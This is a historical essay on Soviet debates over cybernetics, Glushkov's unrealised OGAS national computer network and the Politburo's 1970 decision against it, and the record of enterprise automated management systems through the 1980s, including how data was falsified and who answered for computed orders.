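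Then one of the most advanced machines, the Thinking Ear, learns to hear every sound on Earth. Space has no sounds to hear, so better hearing would be useless, but its program still drives it to improve. The network deals with this contradiction by setting up a Black Box with authority over all the other machines. Whenever a conflict makes a machine falter, the Black Box swallows whatever is causing it. The machines finally charge Adam Adamich with excessive thinking, cut off his head and fit a memory device in its place.

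The story is a farce, but it describes fairly precisely what Ilyenkov feared from a society under one all-embracing control system. The machines do not hate people, but each carries on with a task that has lost its point, because no part of the system can question the task's purpose. The Black Box keeps order by hiding conflicts, much as planners did when they cut households' coal. The man who might have asked awkward questions becomes a component that stores data and does not think, a role Dneprov's mathematicians played for only a few hours.

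Ilyenkov thought that such a society already partly existed. According to Monthly Review, his archive contained a critique of "machine-like socialism" that he could not publish in his lifetime. In it, he described the Soviet state itself as an inhuman machine that treated people as parts, even without computers. On this view, Glushkov's network would have given that machine better equipment.

Ilyenkov was also defending his profession against newcomers who were taking its jobs. By the 1970s former engineers and scientists held many leading posts in Soviet philosophy. In 1974 Boris Ukraintsev, an engineer who had risen through the party apparatus, became director of the Institute of Philosophy, where he set up a section on the philosophical problems of cybernetics. Ilyenkov retaliated in a 1978 satire whose narrator invents a science combining the study of dogs with that of cinema and lists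 his intended collaborators, including an academician with a garbled version of Glushkov's name. Chukhrov insists that Ilyenkov did not oppose research on artificial intelligence, which he considered an indispensable technical aid to thought. He raised a serious objection to the idea that such research could replace philosophy and, with it, the question of what a society should want.

### Control without thought

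Despite their disputes, most of these people saw existing computers as tools. Ilyenkov called the computer an aid to thought, and Kolman called it a part of technology. Kolmogorov believed that thinking machines were possible but did not think any existed yet. Kirtchik finds that scientists, engineers and philosophers came to see the computer as a "tool to think with", more because of their shared beliefs about the social and creative nature of thought than because of the ideological campaign of the early 1950s. This view was still current in 1985, when Germogen Pospelov, who led the Academy of Sciences' committees on artificial intelligence, wrote that a chess tournament with a computer was really a tournament between programmers.

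The agreement settled very little about control, because a thing does not have to think to determine what people do. In his lecture, Kolmogorov imagined an outsider watching human society as people watch an anthill. He said the outsider would soon grasp the importance of railway timetables, since a person who loses one fails to board the right train. A timetable does not think, yet thousands of people arrive on the same platform at the same minute every morning because of it. It has this effect as long as it is definite and people trust it, have orders to follow it or have no alternative. A supply program that issues delivery orders to factories meets the same conditions, and Dneprov's stadium illustrates that the parts of a system can produce an answer without understanding it.

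A railway timetable is merely an instrument through which managers control passengers, because a manager wrote it, can read it through, can foresee roughly what passengers will do and can print a new one next month. These conditions do not hold for every instrument. In a national supply system, ministries would provide the norms, Gosplan the priorities and an institute in Kiev the program. Perhaps nobody could predict which factory would go short on a given day, or explain afterwards exactly why. The computer would still be a tool in Kolman's sense, since people had supplied all its purposes, but nobody would have firm control of it.

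Pospelov's remark about chess has the same weakness. A programmer can write a chess program that beats him. He cannot predict its moves, even though he wrote every line, because otherwise he could play as well as it does. His inability to predict the moves does no harm in chess, because he can stop playing.

In their foreword, Berg, Kolman and Pekelis repeated the 1955 argument that whatever a machine does comes from the people who programmed it. They applied it even to a machine that refuses to solve a problem because it was stated wrongly. In that case, calling the machine a "tool" seems less reassuring. An official whose request it rejects has lost some control over the outcome, even though a programmer intended the machine to behave that way. He needs to know whether he can overrule it and whom he has to ask.

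A thinking machine would not necessarily be in charge of anything. Kantorovich's ability to think did not give him the authority to have factories act on his results, and Gosplan ignored him for years. A computer could acquire that authority by decree, or because officials got used to signing what it printed, without anyone having first decided whether it thinks.

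## 1964 to 1970: the market reform, the ministries and the Politburo's refusal

Glushkov's commission sent its project to the government in June 1964. That October the party leadership removed Khrushchev, and Kosygin, who had ordered the work on the network, became prime minister. He had to choose between two plans for fixing the economy. Glushkov's would cost 20 billion roubles. A group of economists, including Evsei Liberman of Kharkov, had proposed the other, which its supporters said would cost almost nothing.

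Liberman had published his scheme in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, in 1962. Planners would send each enterprise fewer orders and judge it mainly by its profit, and the enterprise would pay bonuses out of what it earned. Permyakov, Dzhalilov and Pivovarov's *After Khrushchev*, a study based on notes of the leadership's meetings, finds that industrial planning became a major subject of those meetings in the spring of 1965. In September Kosygin announced a reform along Liberman's lines, with profit and sales as the main targets. The state went on setting prices and allocating most materials, although writers often call this a market reform.

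### The price of paper

The economists had a good argument for tying bonuses to sales instead of building a computer network. A glassworks with a target in square metres makes thin panes because they earn the bonus, and a network would only speed up the reports to Moscow. If the bonus depends on sales, the glassworks gains nothing from panes that no builder will buy. The director already knows which furnace runs badly and which customers complain, and the new rules give him a reason to act. The government could also reverse the reform by decree if it failed, but it could not recover money spent on computers and cables.

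Sales are a good measure only if customers can refuse the goods and the prices are right. A Soviet builder whose supply order named one glassworks had to take its panes or go without. To see why prices matter, suppose the state charges one rouble for either part in the earlier example of two plants that make Xs and Ys, and the supply agency buys everything they produce. Plant A earns 6 roubles a day from X and only 3 from Y, so it makes only X. Plant B earns 4 roubles either way. Even if B happens to choose Y, the country gets four complete pairs and two useless Xs, for sales of 10 roubles. The best plan would give 4.67 pairs but sales of only 9.33 roubles, so the plants do better on the sales target by making fewer of the pairs the country needs.

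Glushkov's strongest argument starts from the fact that the right price for a product depends on what every other plant is making, which no single director can know. Somebody has to collect the figures and calculate the price, and doing that for a whole economy takes computers. A tractor plant that is 200 tons short of steel also needs to find out which warehouse has some. A profit target gives the plant a reason to look for the steel but no information about where it is.

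The two proposals addressed different faults, so the government could have used a network to work out prices and the reform to make directors respond to them. But Kosygin seems to have treated the two as rivals. In the recollections that Malinovsky prints, Glushkov complains that economists told Kosygin the reform would cost only the paper for the decree and would bring in more money. That estimate ignored the cost of producing the wrong goods at the wrong prices. The reform also failed to get honest figures from enterprises, which responded to the new bonus rules by setting themselves lower targets.

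The party's own newspaper had printed Liberman's scheme three years before the reform, although Pikhorovich, who admires Glushkov, writes that the people behind the reform came out of nowhere. He also thinks the leaders' reasons for choosing it are still unclear. But the prime minister could try it by signing a decree, which gave him an obvious reason to put off a remedy that cost 20 billion roubles.

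### Fedorenko and Glushkov part

Mathematical economists were best placed to combine the two proposals, but Fedorenko, who had sat on Glushkov's commission, was pursuing a rival system of optimal planning. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* dates that system to 1964, the year Glushkov finished the network project.

Glushkov and Fedorenko differed over how much information Moscow needed. In the scheme that Fedorenko's institute developed, each level of the hierarchy sends prices down and gets quantities back. A plant with 10 products and 50 materials would receive 60 prices in each round and return 60 quantities. Officials in Moscow would not need a storekeeper's record of a single late delivery, which Glushkov's network was to store. If Fedorenko was right, the government could do without much of the data traffic that Glushkov was planning for. Glushkov could reply that a plant that had run out of steel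 could not wait for the next round of prices.

Fedorenko's approach also suited Kosygin's reform better, because it gave enterprises a profit to pursue and the state a way to calculate prices. Both men still wanted computers in every region, but the country's leading experts now disagreed about what the computers were for.

### Four years of redrafting

Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration, opposed Glushkov's network from the start. According to Glushkov, he argued that his agency owed its existence to Lenin, was coping well with its tasks and already supplied all the information the state needed for control. The last claim is hard to believe, given how much production the official balances missed. Starovsky also had a lot to lose, because the network would have let other officials get figures without going through his agency.

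In November 1964 Glushkov presented the project to the Presidium of the Council of Ministers and mentioned Starovsky's objections. In response, the ministers gave the project to Starovsky's agency to rework.

Its staff counted the documents that reached the statistical offices in remote Arkhangelsk and Nukus. They assumed that a computer would need 500 operations for every letter or digit, ten times as many as clerks with adding machines needed, and concluded that each office needed a computer doing 2,000 operations a second. Glushkov thought this ridiculous. At 500 operations per character, such a computer would process four characters a second, roughly the speed of a good typist. A Strela computer from the 1950s could have done it. The calculation also covered only the existing reports, whereas Glushkov's purpose was to collect information that those reports left out.

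Another commission reviewed the draft and rejected it, noting that it left out planning, which Glushkov's version had included. Glushkov was the only member who wanted to go ahead. He proposed marking the draft as unsatisfactory but starting on the technical design anyway. The others outvoted him, and the government told Gosplan to begin again. By 1968, he recalled, Gosplan had produced only a draft decree under which each ministry would build its own system and the systems would be joined together later. He compared the result to *solyanka*, a soup of mixed ingredients.

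### The ministries, the planners and the directors

Archival evidence supports the part of this story about the ministries. *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2024) describes a March 1966 decree that made each ministry responsible for its own computer systems. A second decree, in September 1967, set a target of introducing 574 automated management systems during the five-year plan then under way, including 28 that would each serve a whole branch of industry.

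Joining the 28 systems later would be much harder than it looked. If each had its own code numbers for goods, and one recorded sheet steel in tons while another recorded it in sheets, connecting every system directly to every other would take 378 translation tables, one for each pair. If all the ministries adopted a common code at the start, they would need none.

The ministries had little reason to want a system that would give outsiders a direct view of their factories. Khrushchev had abolished most industrial ministries in 1957 and handed their factories to regional councils, and the ministries had only just recovered them when Kosygin's reform brought the ministries back in 1965. The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* describes each ministry building a separate system to protect its power. Glushkov remembered getting orders signed for 600 systems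 in nine ministries to follow one standard design, which his team had developed for a radio plant at Kuntsevo. Only one ministry really did so. Several of the others already had working systems of their own, so vanity and secrecy were not their only reasons for refusing.

Gosplan's interests were more mixed. Glushkov found its staff very helpful when he studied their work, and the network was meant to give Gosplan independent figures for checking what ministries told it. But it would also have exposed planners to scrutiny. A planner who closed a gap in the coal balance by cutting households' supplies did not have to show anyone the alternatives. If the ministries could see the same figures, those who lost out could ask why he had chosen them. No Gosplan official is on record as objecting for this reason, so the motive is an inference from the planners' position.

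The same is true of the factory directors. A director who kept 60 tons of undeclared steel had protection against late deliveries, and a network that recorded every receipt would have made the steel hard to hide. If a planner had then given it to another factory, the next late delivery would have stopped production at the director's own plant. Hiding stocks was bad for the economy but sensible for the plant, and exposing them would have helped only if somebody had fixed the supply system first.

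Directors did not dislike computers themselves. When Glushkov spoke at a conference in Lvov in 1965, Stepan Petrovsky, who ran the local television factory, offered his plant for an automated management system and promised full support. With a computer inside the factory, Petrovsky could see his own stocks without revealing them to Moscow.

### The meeting in the Kremlin

By the end of the 1960s the Soviet leadership had learned that the Americans were building ARPANET, a network linking computers in different cities. Glushkov wrote to Andrei Kirilenko, a secretary of the Central Committee, urging him to return to the 1964 project. Kirilenko set up another commission, although Glushkov had begged him not to. It started work in April 1969 under Vladimir Kirillin, a deputy prime minister who also headed the State Committee for Science and Technology, with Glushkov as his deputy.

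This time Glushkov concentrated on who would run the project. The heads of the rocket and nuclear programmes had been able to take their problems straight to a member of the Politburo, but Glushkov had no member he could approach this way. The commission therefore proposed a State Committee for the Improvement of Management, with ten to fifteen research institutes attached. In 1959, Kitov had asked for a special body with wide powers for much the same reason.

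According to Glushkov, the Politburo considered the proposal twice. At one session, members agreed that the country needed OGAS and argued only about whether to create the new committee. Everyone on the commission except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, had accepted the committee.

*The Soviet InterNyet*, an article by Peters published by the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, dates the decisive session to the morning of 1 October 1970, while Bodrova and Kalinov date the decision to 30 September. Brezhnev was in Baku for the fiftieth anniversary of Soviet Azerbaijan, and Kosygin was in Egypt for President Nasser's funeral. Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, took the chair. As they came in, Kirillin whispered to Glushkov that something had happened, but that he didn't know what.

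Kirillin and Glushkov spoke first and answered questions. Then Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk, where a computer switched the lights on and off and played music when a hen laid an egg. Egg production had risen, he said, and the country should automate all its poultry farms before it thought about anything as foolish as a national system. Glushkov laughed, Garbuzov shook a finger at him, and Suslov reminded Garbuzov that he was not chairing the meeting.

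Garbuzov's speech sounds absurd, but Glushkov had lost the argument and had no reason to make it sound better when he told the story more than eleven years later. The speech does contain a reasonable point. The farm had a modest computer and a result that anyone could count, while the finance minister would have had to find billions for a network whose returns Glushkov could only estimate. However, a computer on every poultry farm would not have helped a tractor plant find steel, so starting with such computers, as Garbuzov proposed, would not have led to the national system even at a later stage.

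Suslov closed by saying that they might be making a mistake in not adopting the whole project, but that it was too revolutionary to carry out at once. When he asked Glushkov what he thought, Glushkov answered that economic trouble would force them to come back to the question in the second half of the 1970s.

The Politburo approved a Main Administration for Computing Technology inside Kirillin's existing committee, and a new research institute for problems of organization and management. The party and the government then issued a joint decree on 8 October. Glushkov saw this as a defeat because the independent state committee had shrunk to a department, and the decision kept the computing centres but dropped the economic models that were supposed to run on them. Bodrova and Kalinov, working from the party's files, write instead that the Politburo supported the commission's proposals. The leadership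 evidently accepted enough of the proposals to describe the decision as approval, and it kept using the name OGAS in public.

The evidence for these details varies in strength:

| Detail | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Kirillin's commission began work in April 1969 | Party archives |
| Brezhnev and Kosygin were away | Glushkov, and consistent with the dates of the public events |
| Garbuzov talked about hens, and Suslov had doubts | Glushkov alone |
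| The Politburo approved a department and an institute | Party archives and the decree of 8 October |
| The decision left out the economic models | Glushkov alone |
| Garbuzov had warned Kosygin about the new committee | Glushkov, who heard of it two years later |

Garbuzov's warning to Kosygin may matter most. Glushkov learned that Garbuzov, the finance minister, had told Kosygin that the Central Committee would use the new state committee to check the economic decisions of Kosygin and the Council of Ministers. By Glushkov's account, this turned Kosygin against the proposal and ensured that it would fail. That would explain why a project Kosygin had ordered in 1962 lost in a meeting he did not attend, where his own finance minister led the opposition.

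Glushkov does not name his informant, so the story is hearsay, but it fits what else is known about Brezhnev and Kosygin. After 1965 the party's departments were overtaking the Council of Ministers in economic matters, and the CIA's *Brezhnev's Struggle for Dominance* has a chapter on the competition between the two men. Kosygin could therefore have believed in computers and still objected to giving his rivals a better view of his work.

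In November, Kirilenko told Glushkov that he would be Kirillin's first deputy and that Brezhnev had already agreed. Glushkov refused. He said nobody could build even a simple rocket from that position, let alone a new system for running the economy, and he would get the blame for the failure. Kirilenko spent an hour alternately coaxing and abusing him, then gave the post to a friend, Dmitry Zhimerin. Glushkov agreed to be scientific supervisor of the new institute.

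### Punch cards and the Kremlin

Glushkov believed that the Americans had also worked against him, and he described two articles in the Western press. One, by Victor Zorza in the *Washington Post*, had a headline to the effect that punch cards ran the Kremlin. It said that Glushkov, the "tsar of Soviet cybernetics", proposed to replace the Soviet leaders with computers. The other, in Britain's *Guardian*, said that the network was really a project of the KGB, the Soviet security police, to watch citizens and store their thoughts in data banks. Glushkov thought that the first article was meant for Soviet leaders and the second for educated Soviet readers, and he suspected that the CIA was behind them.

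The articles cannot have caused the refusal of 1970 if his chronology is right. He recalled that they appeared after the first public mention of OGAS, in early 1971, in connection with the party's Twenty-Fourth Congress. They may have made later negotiations harder. He said the article about the KGB circulated widely in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, but he could not name a decision that either article had changed.

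Glushkov had better evidence about Soviet publications. In March 1972 the newspaper *Izvestia* ran an article by Boris Milner, of the Institute of the United States and Canada, arguing that American demand for computers had fallen. Economists back from trips to America told the Central Committee that computers were a fashion, like abstract painting. Glushkov says this disoriented the leaders. He arranged for the Soviet embassy in Washington to send the Politburo a report on how Americans really used computers, and he thought the report softened the effect.

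The CIA was interested in Soviet cybernetics. Baltic Worlds describes a secret 1964 report that the agency sent to about a hundred officials on the planned "Unified Information Net". It also describes a 1966 list of 350 computer centres that might become part of the net. Few of these centres had more than one machine, and none belonged to a network. The agency's alarm may have given it a motive to plant hostile articles, but is not evidence that it did.

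The electronic payments in Glushkov's first design would have recorded everyone's purchases, so the charge about surveillance deserved an answer, whoever was behind it. Glushkov took the article as an insult, and in the account he dictated he did not discuss what would prevent the payment records from being used for surveillance.

### Why historians think it failed

Slava Gerovitch's 2008 article, summarized in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, treats the technical proposals as political ones. It traces how five groups, including liberal economists and government officials, reshaped the idea of a network to suit themselves. In Baltic Worlds, Gerovitch argues that computerized decisions threatened the hierarchy of power, and that officials reviewed and reorganized the reform until it stopped. The network then had no clear purpose. *A lost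 cyber utopia* (2020) quotes his view that the basic mistake was trying to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), puts more weight on rivalry between institutions. He argues that the Americans built ARPANET with well-managed state subsidies and cooperation between researchers, while Soviet agencies competed without restraint, the reverse of the usual picture of the Cold War. This explains the behavior of Starovsky, Garbuzov and the ministries well. The comparison with ARPANET is uneven, however, because the four research sites that started it in 1969 gave up very little by exchanging files, while Glushkov was asking ministries to show their accounts to the people who set their targets.

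Gerovitch's explanation accounts better for the form of the 1970 decision. If rivalry had been the only obstacle, a compromise should have produced a smaller version of the same project. Instead the leaders kept the machines and, if Glushkov is right, removed the part that would have changed how the government made decisions. Buckermann's *On Socialist Cybernetics* goes further and argues that socialist states strengthened themselves by breaking up the possibilities such systems offered.

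Writers who sympathize with Glushkov tend to see the Politburo's refusal as a lost chance to save the Soviet economy. Malinovsky thinks the leaders understood that scientific management would take away their power, and Pikhorovich blames the turn to the market. But Kosygin's market reform had lost most of its momentum by 1970, and the Politburo still did not adopt the full project. Malinovsky concedes that the plan was premature because the computers of the time were not good enough.

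Even with every ministry in favour, the Soviet Union could not have built Glushkov's network quickly. The network needed about 20,000 local centres. According to Bodrova and Kalinov, the country had 1,470 computers in operation in 1967, against more than 40,000 in the United States. Glushkov wanted 5 billion roubles for the first five years. In September 1969 Konstantin Rudnev, the minister who supplied much of the equipment, complained to Kosygin that Gosplan had allocated only 12 million of the 68 million roubles promised for new construction in 1969 and 1970. His factories were also short of magnetic tape and of paper for punch cards.

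Much of the evidence about motives traces back to Glushkov. Bodrova and Kalinov use party files for the decrees and the money, but they cite Glushkov's recollections for the names of the main opponents. Agreement between accounts that rely on him is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### Objections to machines making decisions

Hardly any of the recorded opposition concerned human control over machines. Starovsky said the existing statistics were good enough. The economists said the network cost too much, and Garbuzov wanted to use computers on poultry farms first. According to P2P Foundation, some liberals resented OGAS as excessive central control, but they were worried about Moscow's power over the rest of the country. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* names the ministries, Gosplan and the Central Statistical Administration as the main opponents and says the two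 agencies feared losing influence. Nobody is known to have asked whether an official could overrule a program, or who would answer for its mistakes.

Kirilenko came a little closer to raising the question of machines replacing rulers. Malinovsky reports that Kirilenko told Glushkov he could raise a factory's efficiency by 5 percent just by making a speech to the workers, which was better than Glushkov's 2 percent. He was defending leadership by people, specifically his own, against management by calculation. Zorza's article raised the question more directly, but it appeared in a foreign newspaper after the decision.

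This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the record comes from Glushkov, who remembered the Politburo arguing about the new state committee. The 1970 proposal again included economic models. The closest he comes to reporting a reason for dropping them is Suslov's remark that the whole project was too revolutionary to carry out at once. Suslov may have meant the power of the new committee, the role of the computers, or both.

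## Automated management in practice: what computers were allowed to decide, 1967 to 1987

After the Politburo's refusal of 1970, each ministry kept installing automated management systems (ASUs) in its own offices and factories, and by the end of 1985 the country had 8,662 of them. The figures below come from the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor wrote largely from Soviet journals and books.

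| Systems introduced | Enterprises and local bodies | Ministries and agencies | Control of industrial processes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 225 | 19 | 170 | 414 |
| 1971–75 | 1,577 | 168 | 564 | 2,309 |
| 1976–80 | 976 | 92 | 1,306 | 2,374 |
| 1981–85 | 894 | 60 | 2,611 | 3,565 |
| Total | 3,672 | 339 | 4,651 | 8,662 |

The programme soon fell behind the 1967 decree, which had called for 574 systems by 1970. Management systems for enterprises peaked in the early 1970s, and by the 1980s almost three quarters of new systems helped to regulate equipment such as furnaces and chemical plant. These were easier to get working because they took most of their data from instruments, while management systems depended on figures that people supplied and could alter.

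The state allotted 1 billion roubles for separate systems in 1966–70, 3 to 5 billion in the next five years, 6 billion in the five after that and a projected 11 billion for 1981–85. The total of 21 to 23 billion is slightly more than the 20 billion Glushkov had wanted for the whole national network, though the sums are not strictly comparable because much of the later money went on process control. Still, cost alone cannot explain why the country never got a network. Few of its enterprise computers had a direct link to a ministry or regional centre.

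Only 8.4 percent of the 44,000 industrial enterprises had their own automated management system, though about a third of those with more than 500 employees did. Most of the others did their calculations on small office machines or sent them to computing stations, many of which belonged to the Central Statistical Administration. In 1980 that agency still did 40 percent of its work without computers, on adding machines and punched-card tabulators.

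### Mostly bookkeeping

In the 1970s, accounting made up 40 to 50 percent of the calculations in enterprise systems, according to the CIA study. Planning made up about another 40 percent, mostly turning the ministry's targets into a detailed annual plan. A 1984 survey of Lithuanian enterprises put more than 70 percent of tasks in a category that seems to mean accounting. These surveys count calculations, so they do not show how often managers altered a result before acting on it.

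The planning work was worth automating. At one Moscow electrical factory, the annual plan contained more than 8,000 documents and 4 million items of data. The planning department of a large enterprise could take six months to draw up such a plan. Recalculating it after the ministry changed the targets could take another three or four months, and the ministry might change them again in that time.

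Few enterprises used their computers to search for the best plan, which was the purpose of Kantorovich's mathematics. Of 22 models specialists created for the construction industry, only two were in practical use a decade later. Yet E. Ya. Sture, who wrote about the Latvian republic's planning system, reported that about 20 percent of its thousand or so tasks used economic-mathematical methods and that these tasks produced more than 80 percent of its economic benefit. His article appears in JPRS's *USSR Report Cybernetics, Computers and Automation Technology* (1987), a US government volume of translated Soviet articles, mostly from 1986.

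Computers could not have paid for themselves by automating bookkeeping alone. In another article in the JPRS volume, A. M. Kizhner calculated that the machines cost so much that a management system would lose money even if it eliminated every administrative job in an enterprise. To cover its cost, the system had to raise output or improve sales, which required running the factory differently.

### The television plant in Lviv

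The best-known attempt was at the television plant in Lviv (Lvov in Russian), whose director had volunteered it to Glushkov in 1965. Lviv Center's *AEMS Can Do More*, a commentary on a 1975 television report, dates the system's development to 1964–69 and calls it the first of its kind in the Soviet Union.

The computer at the Lviv plant received signals from five warehouses and kept a record of finished output. Evdokimov and Kravchenko (2021), in *Automated Control Systems as a Strategic Tool*, write that this cut the plant's stocks by 15 percent and shortened the production cycle. They do not explain how anyone measured the reduction. They also write that a working version of OGAS connected computers at 20,000 enterprises in 1964, when Glushkov had only a draft of it, so their 15 percent figure needs better support.

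Such a saving is plausible, though. If a foreman can't see what the other four warehouses hold, each warehouse has to keep its own reserve of picture tubes. Once he can find a tube in any of them, the plant can manage with a smaller reserve without letting a computer decide anything. Further savings were limited because higher authorities set the norms for an enterprise's stocks, and the amount it held depended mainly on how much the supplier sent at a time.

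The plant ran into the same limit on the production line. Its designers built a monitoring system that could plan supplies to the minute, but the official supply plan was precise only to within three or four months. Although the system was supposed to reduce lost working time substantially, the losses "barely changed", according to the CIA study. Predicting when a bench will run out of tubes can prevent a stoppage only if someone can fetch more in time. The plant could not count on that when delivery dates were uncertain by months.

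Other plants reported larger successes. The Barnaul Radio Factory, another showpiece, credited optimal planning with a 7 percent rise in production. Fedorenko claimed that optimization models cut unit costs by 5 to 7 percent. The CIA's contractor accepted that some enterprises might have gained a great deal, but found the general evidence inconclusive. Most of it rested on formal calculations of "economic effectiveness" that were doubtful at best and sometimes deliberately distorted. The Barnaul figure also comes without a comparison. Soviet factories were under pressure to produce more every year, so a plant that installed a computer might have raised its output without one.

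### Gosplan's own system

Gosplan was meanwhile building a system for its own calculations. The first phase started operating in 1977 and, with its counterparts in the republics, handled more than 3,300 planning problems. By the mid-1980s the number had reached 11,000. In 1981 Gosplan began connecting its most important calculations in a "central task complex". The complex consisted of 258 tasks in 37 departments, and planners used it in preparing the five-year plan for 1986–90.

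V. V. Shcherbinkin and Ya. M. Urinson describe the complex in the JPRS volume. Of its 258 tasks, 169 were used directly to draw up balances, which had been the planners' main tool since long before computers. The complex covered 218 kinds of industrial product and 17 kinds of farm product, roughly as much detail as Gosplan's old control figures. A computer could now very quickly trace how a change in steel affected coal, but such broad categories still hid shortages of particular goods.

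The two authors admit that strict formal procedures could handle only a limited number of planning tasks, mostly simple ones. For the rest, planners at Gosplan increasingly used small computers to call up a table, edit some of the figures and send it on. Different kinds of computer exchanged results on reels of magnetic tape.

Ukraine's planning committee developed a more ambitious procedure, close in spirit to Glushkov's DISPLAN. M. T. Matveyev and V. V. Kiyan explain it in the same volume. In an invented example, the plan calculates cement output by multiplying 10 kilns by 10 tons each, then uses that figure to calculate how many flats the republic can build. A planner who wants more housing raises the cement figure from 100 tons to 110.

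The computer first shows the consequences in two rows, headed "was" and "becomes", which here might read 50 flats and 55 flats. If the planner agrees, it shows the figures from which it calculated the cement, with one row for what each "is" and an empty row for what it "must be". The planner has to fill in the second row so that the calculation gives 110 tons. He can enter either 11 kilns or 11 tons per kiln.

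Either entry, the extra kiln or the higher norm, balances the plan. With the extra kiln, the program must also check the steel and labour needed to build it, whereas the higher norm may end the check at once because nothing has to be built. Planners already tended to set norms too optimistically, and this procedure would have let them do so faster. It did leave every choice with a person, as its designers intended.

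### What "man–machine" came to mean

The designers of the first systems had expected computers to do more. In *Technology and Decision Making*, Conyngham (1980) describes OGAS as a technological successor to the failed economic reform of 1965, and defines an ASU as a man–machine system that took over some decisions people had previously made. Fedorenko wrote in 1974 that the new methods should become part of the structure of management and serve as "its foundation", and that this would guarantee "the choice of optimal decisions".

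By 1986 the economist Viktor Danilov-Danilyan thought this idea had already been abandoned in practice. In his article in the JPRS volume, he endorsed a proposal to rename the systems to show that they "service" management rather than perform it. He noted that a ministry's computers only supplied information to the people who ran its branch of industry. He considered management creative by nature, because people both manage and are managed, and held that a computer could take over only the auxiliary work.

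He mostly asserted the point about creativity, but he also had a mathematical argument. Because a planner is unsure of his data, he always has several versions of a problem to give the computer, each with slightly different figures. The computer can find the best plan for each version, but the mathematics gives no rule for choosing among those plans.

The earlier example of two plants, which make parts X and Y for use in pairs, shows what he meant. Plant A could make 6 Xs a day. Suppose the planner now suspects that the true number is 5.

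| Share of plant A's day spent on X | Pairs if A can make 6 Xs | Pairs if A can make 5 Xs |
|---|---|---|
| 7/9, the best plan for 6 | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| 7/8, the best plan for 5 | 4.38 | 4.38 |

The first plan is a gamble and the second is safe, so the choice depends on how likely the higher figure is and how much harm a shortage would do. Neither calculation includes these factors, though a programmer could add them. If the goal is the highest average result, the first plan is better whenever the chance of 6 is above five in eight. The computer would then make the choice, but somebody would have to estimate that chance. The director of plant A knows the most about it but has good reasons not to share what he knows.

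The systems in use generally followed Danilov-Danilyan's description. A program for Uzbekistan's planning committee could search for the best way to divide equipment or labour among four sectors of the economy, but only within upper and lower limits that specialists had entered. In Lithuania, planners settled conflicts between figures according to their authority.

The fishing ministry had one of the more successful arrangements. A computer calculated assignments for trawlers, and captains could choose plans that were 3 to 4 percent better than the traditional ones and 7 to 8 percent worse than the calculated best. The ministry gave up most of the possible gain but got plans that captains would follow. The CIA study describes this as an example of managers accepting a model once it allowed for Soviet conditions.

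### Who answered for a bad order

If a manager signs whatever the computer prints, it matters who is to blame when the order is wrong. Sture wrote that developers should answer for the design they proposed, and managers for setting the tasks properly and using the system competently.

The rule is sensible but hard to apply. Suppose a factory follows a computed supply order and ends up 2,000 circuit boards short. An engineer may have entered too low a norm, a planner may have misjudged next year's orders, or the program may contain an error. The manager could also have noticed that the total looked small. Sture did not say who would decide among these explanations or what the penalty would be.

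The mathematician Nikita Moiseyev complained in 1986 that when a Soviet computer broke down, its manufacturer blamed the plants that supplied the components, and those plants blamed suppliers in another ministry. He said that many were at fault but there was "no one to call to account".

The CIA study suggests that managers did not welcome the computer, because it would make falsified figures harder to excuse. Directors who were caught could sometimes blame a clerk's mistake in arithmetic, which would be harder to do once a machine did the arithmetic.

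### How the systems failed

Directors found it harder to pad their requests for materials once a computer did the calculation. Suppose a product takes 10 kilograms of steel, the plan calls for 1,000 units, and the director wants 12 tons instead of the necessary 10. He can enter a false norm of 12 kilograms per unit, but that norm also goes into the production schedule, where the program calculates that 10 tons of steel will make only 833 units. If he instead changes the total on the printout, anyone can check it with one multiplication.

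Separate files protected the director from scrutiny. In the early systems, the supply department, the shop floor and the bookkeepers each kept their own data, so their figures did not have to agree. These systems could replace clerks without exposing hidden capacity or the wages paid to workers who had stood idle because supplies were late. According to the CIA's contractor, a fully connected system with direct measurement on the shop floor would have left the director "naked before his critics".

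Sture knew that people sometimes distorted data on purpose. His remedy was to base important decisions only on a shared data bank and to forbid officials to bypass it. This should reduce neglect, since people take more care with figures that somebody uses. He noted that officials in Latvia had insisted on adding many items to a register of enterprises, and that only about a fifth of its data was in use. But the remedy could easily encourage deliberate falsification, because people have more reason to falsify a figure that determines how much steel a plant gets than one that nobody reads.

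Even honest figures often failed to match between systems. Departments calculated the same quantity by different methods, and each organized its own data processing. One speaker in a mid-1980s discussion complained that the systems had become so separate that joining them would now be "very complicated and expensive". Danilov-Danilyan replied that a single integrated system was the wrong aim. He argued that an enterprise's management system should be as independent as the enterprise, and that the systems only needed to exchange data automatically. He was rejecting the central idea of OGAS at a time when the government was promising enterprises more independence.

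People could ignore a calculation even when it was accurate. The Barnaul factory sent its ministry correct, computed requests for supplies, and the ministry cut them as usual. Officials had some reason to do so, because if they had treated a printout as proof of need, any enterprise with a computer could have padded its requests. In the oil industry, specialists calculated optimal production plans unrelated to the official targets, and workers followed the targets because their bonuses depended on them. The industry's ministry had to divide its own target among enterprises, none of which could meet its share.

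The most common large computers still broke down about once a week, which gave people a further reason to distrust them. Yakovlov (1986), in *Use of Prototype Programs in Modification of ASU Software*, warned that departments in a plant lost faith in the computer centre when programmers were slow to correct errors.

Designers usually computerized the existing procedure without changing it. Enterprises had to request metals 125 days before the start of the year, but most did not learn what they would be making until about a month before it. They therefore entered a guess about next year's output, and the computer multiplied it by thousands of norms, as clerks had previously done more slowly.

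When designers did try to change what a factory made, the incentives often worked against them. Specialists at one institute worked out how to use less metal in pipes. The producers' reported results got worse, probably because their targets rewarded weight. Gosplan rejected the plan, and customers did not want the resulting mix of pipes. A Soviet critic concluded that only the institute that proposed the method gained from it.

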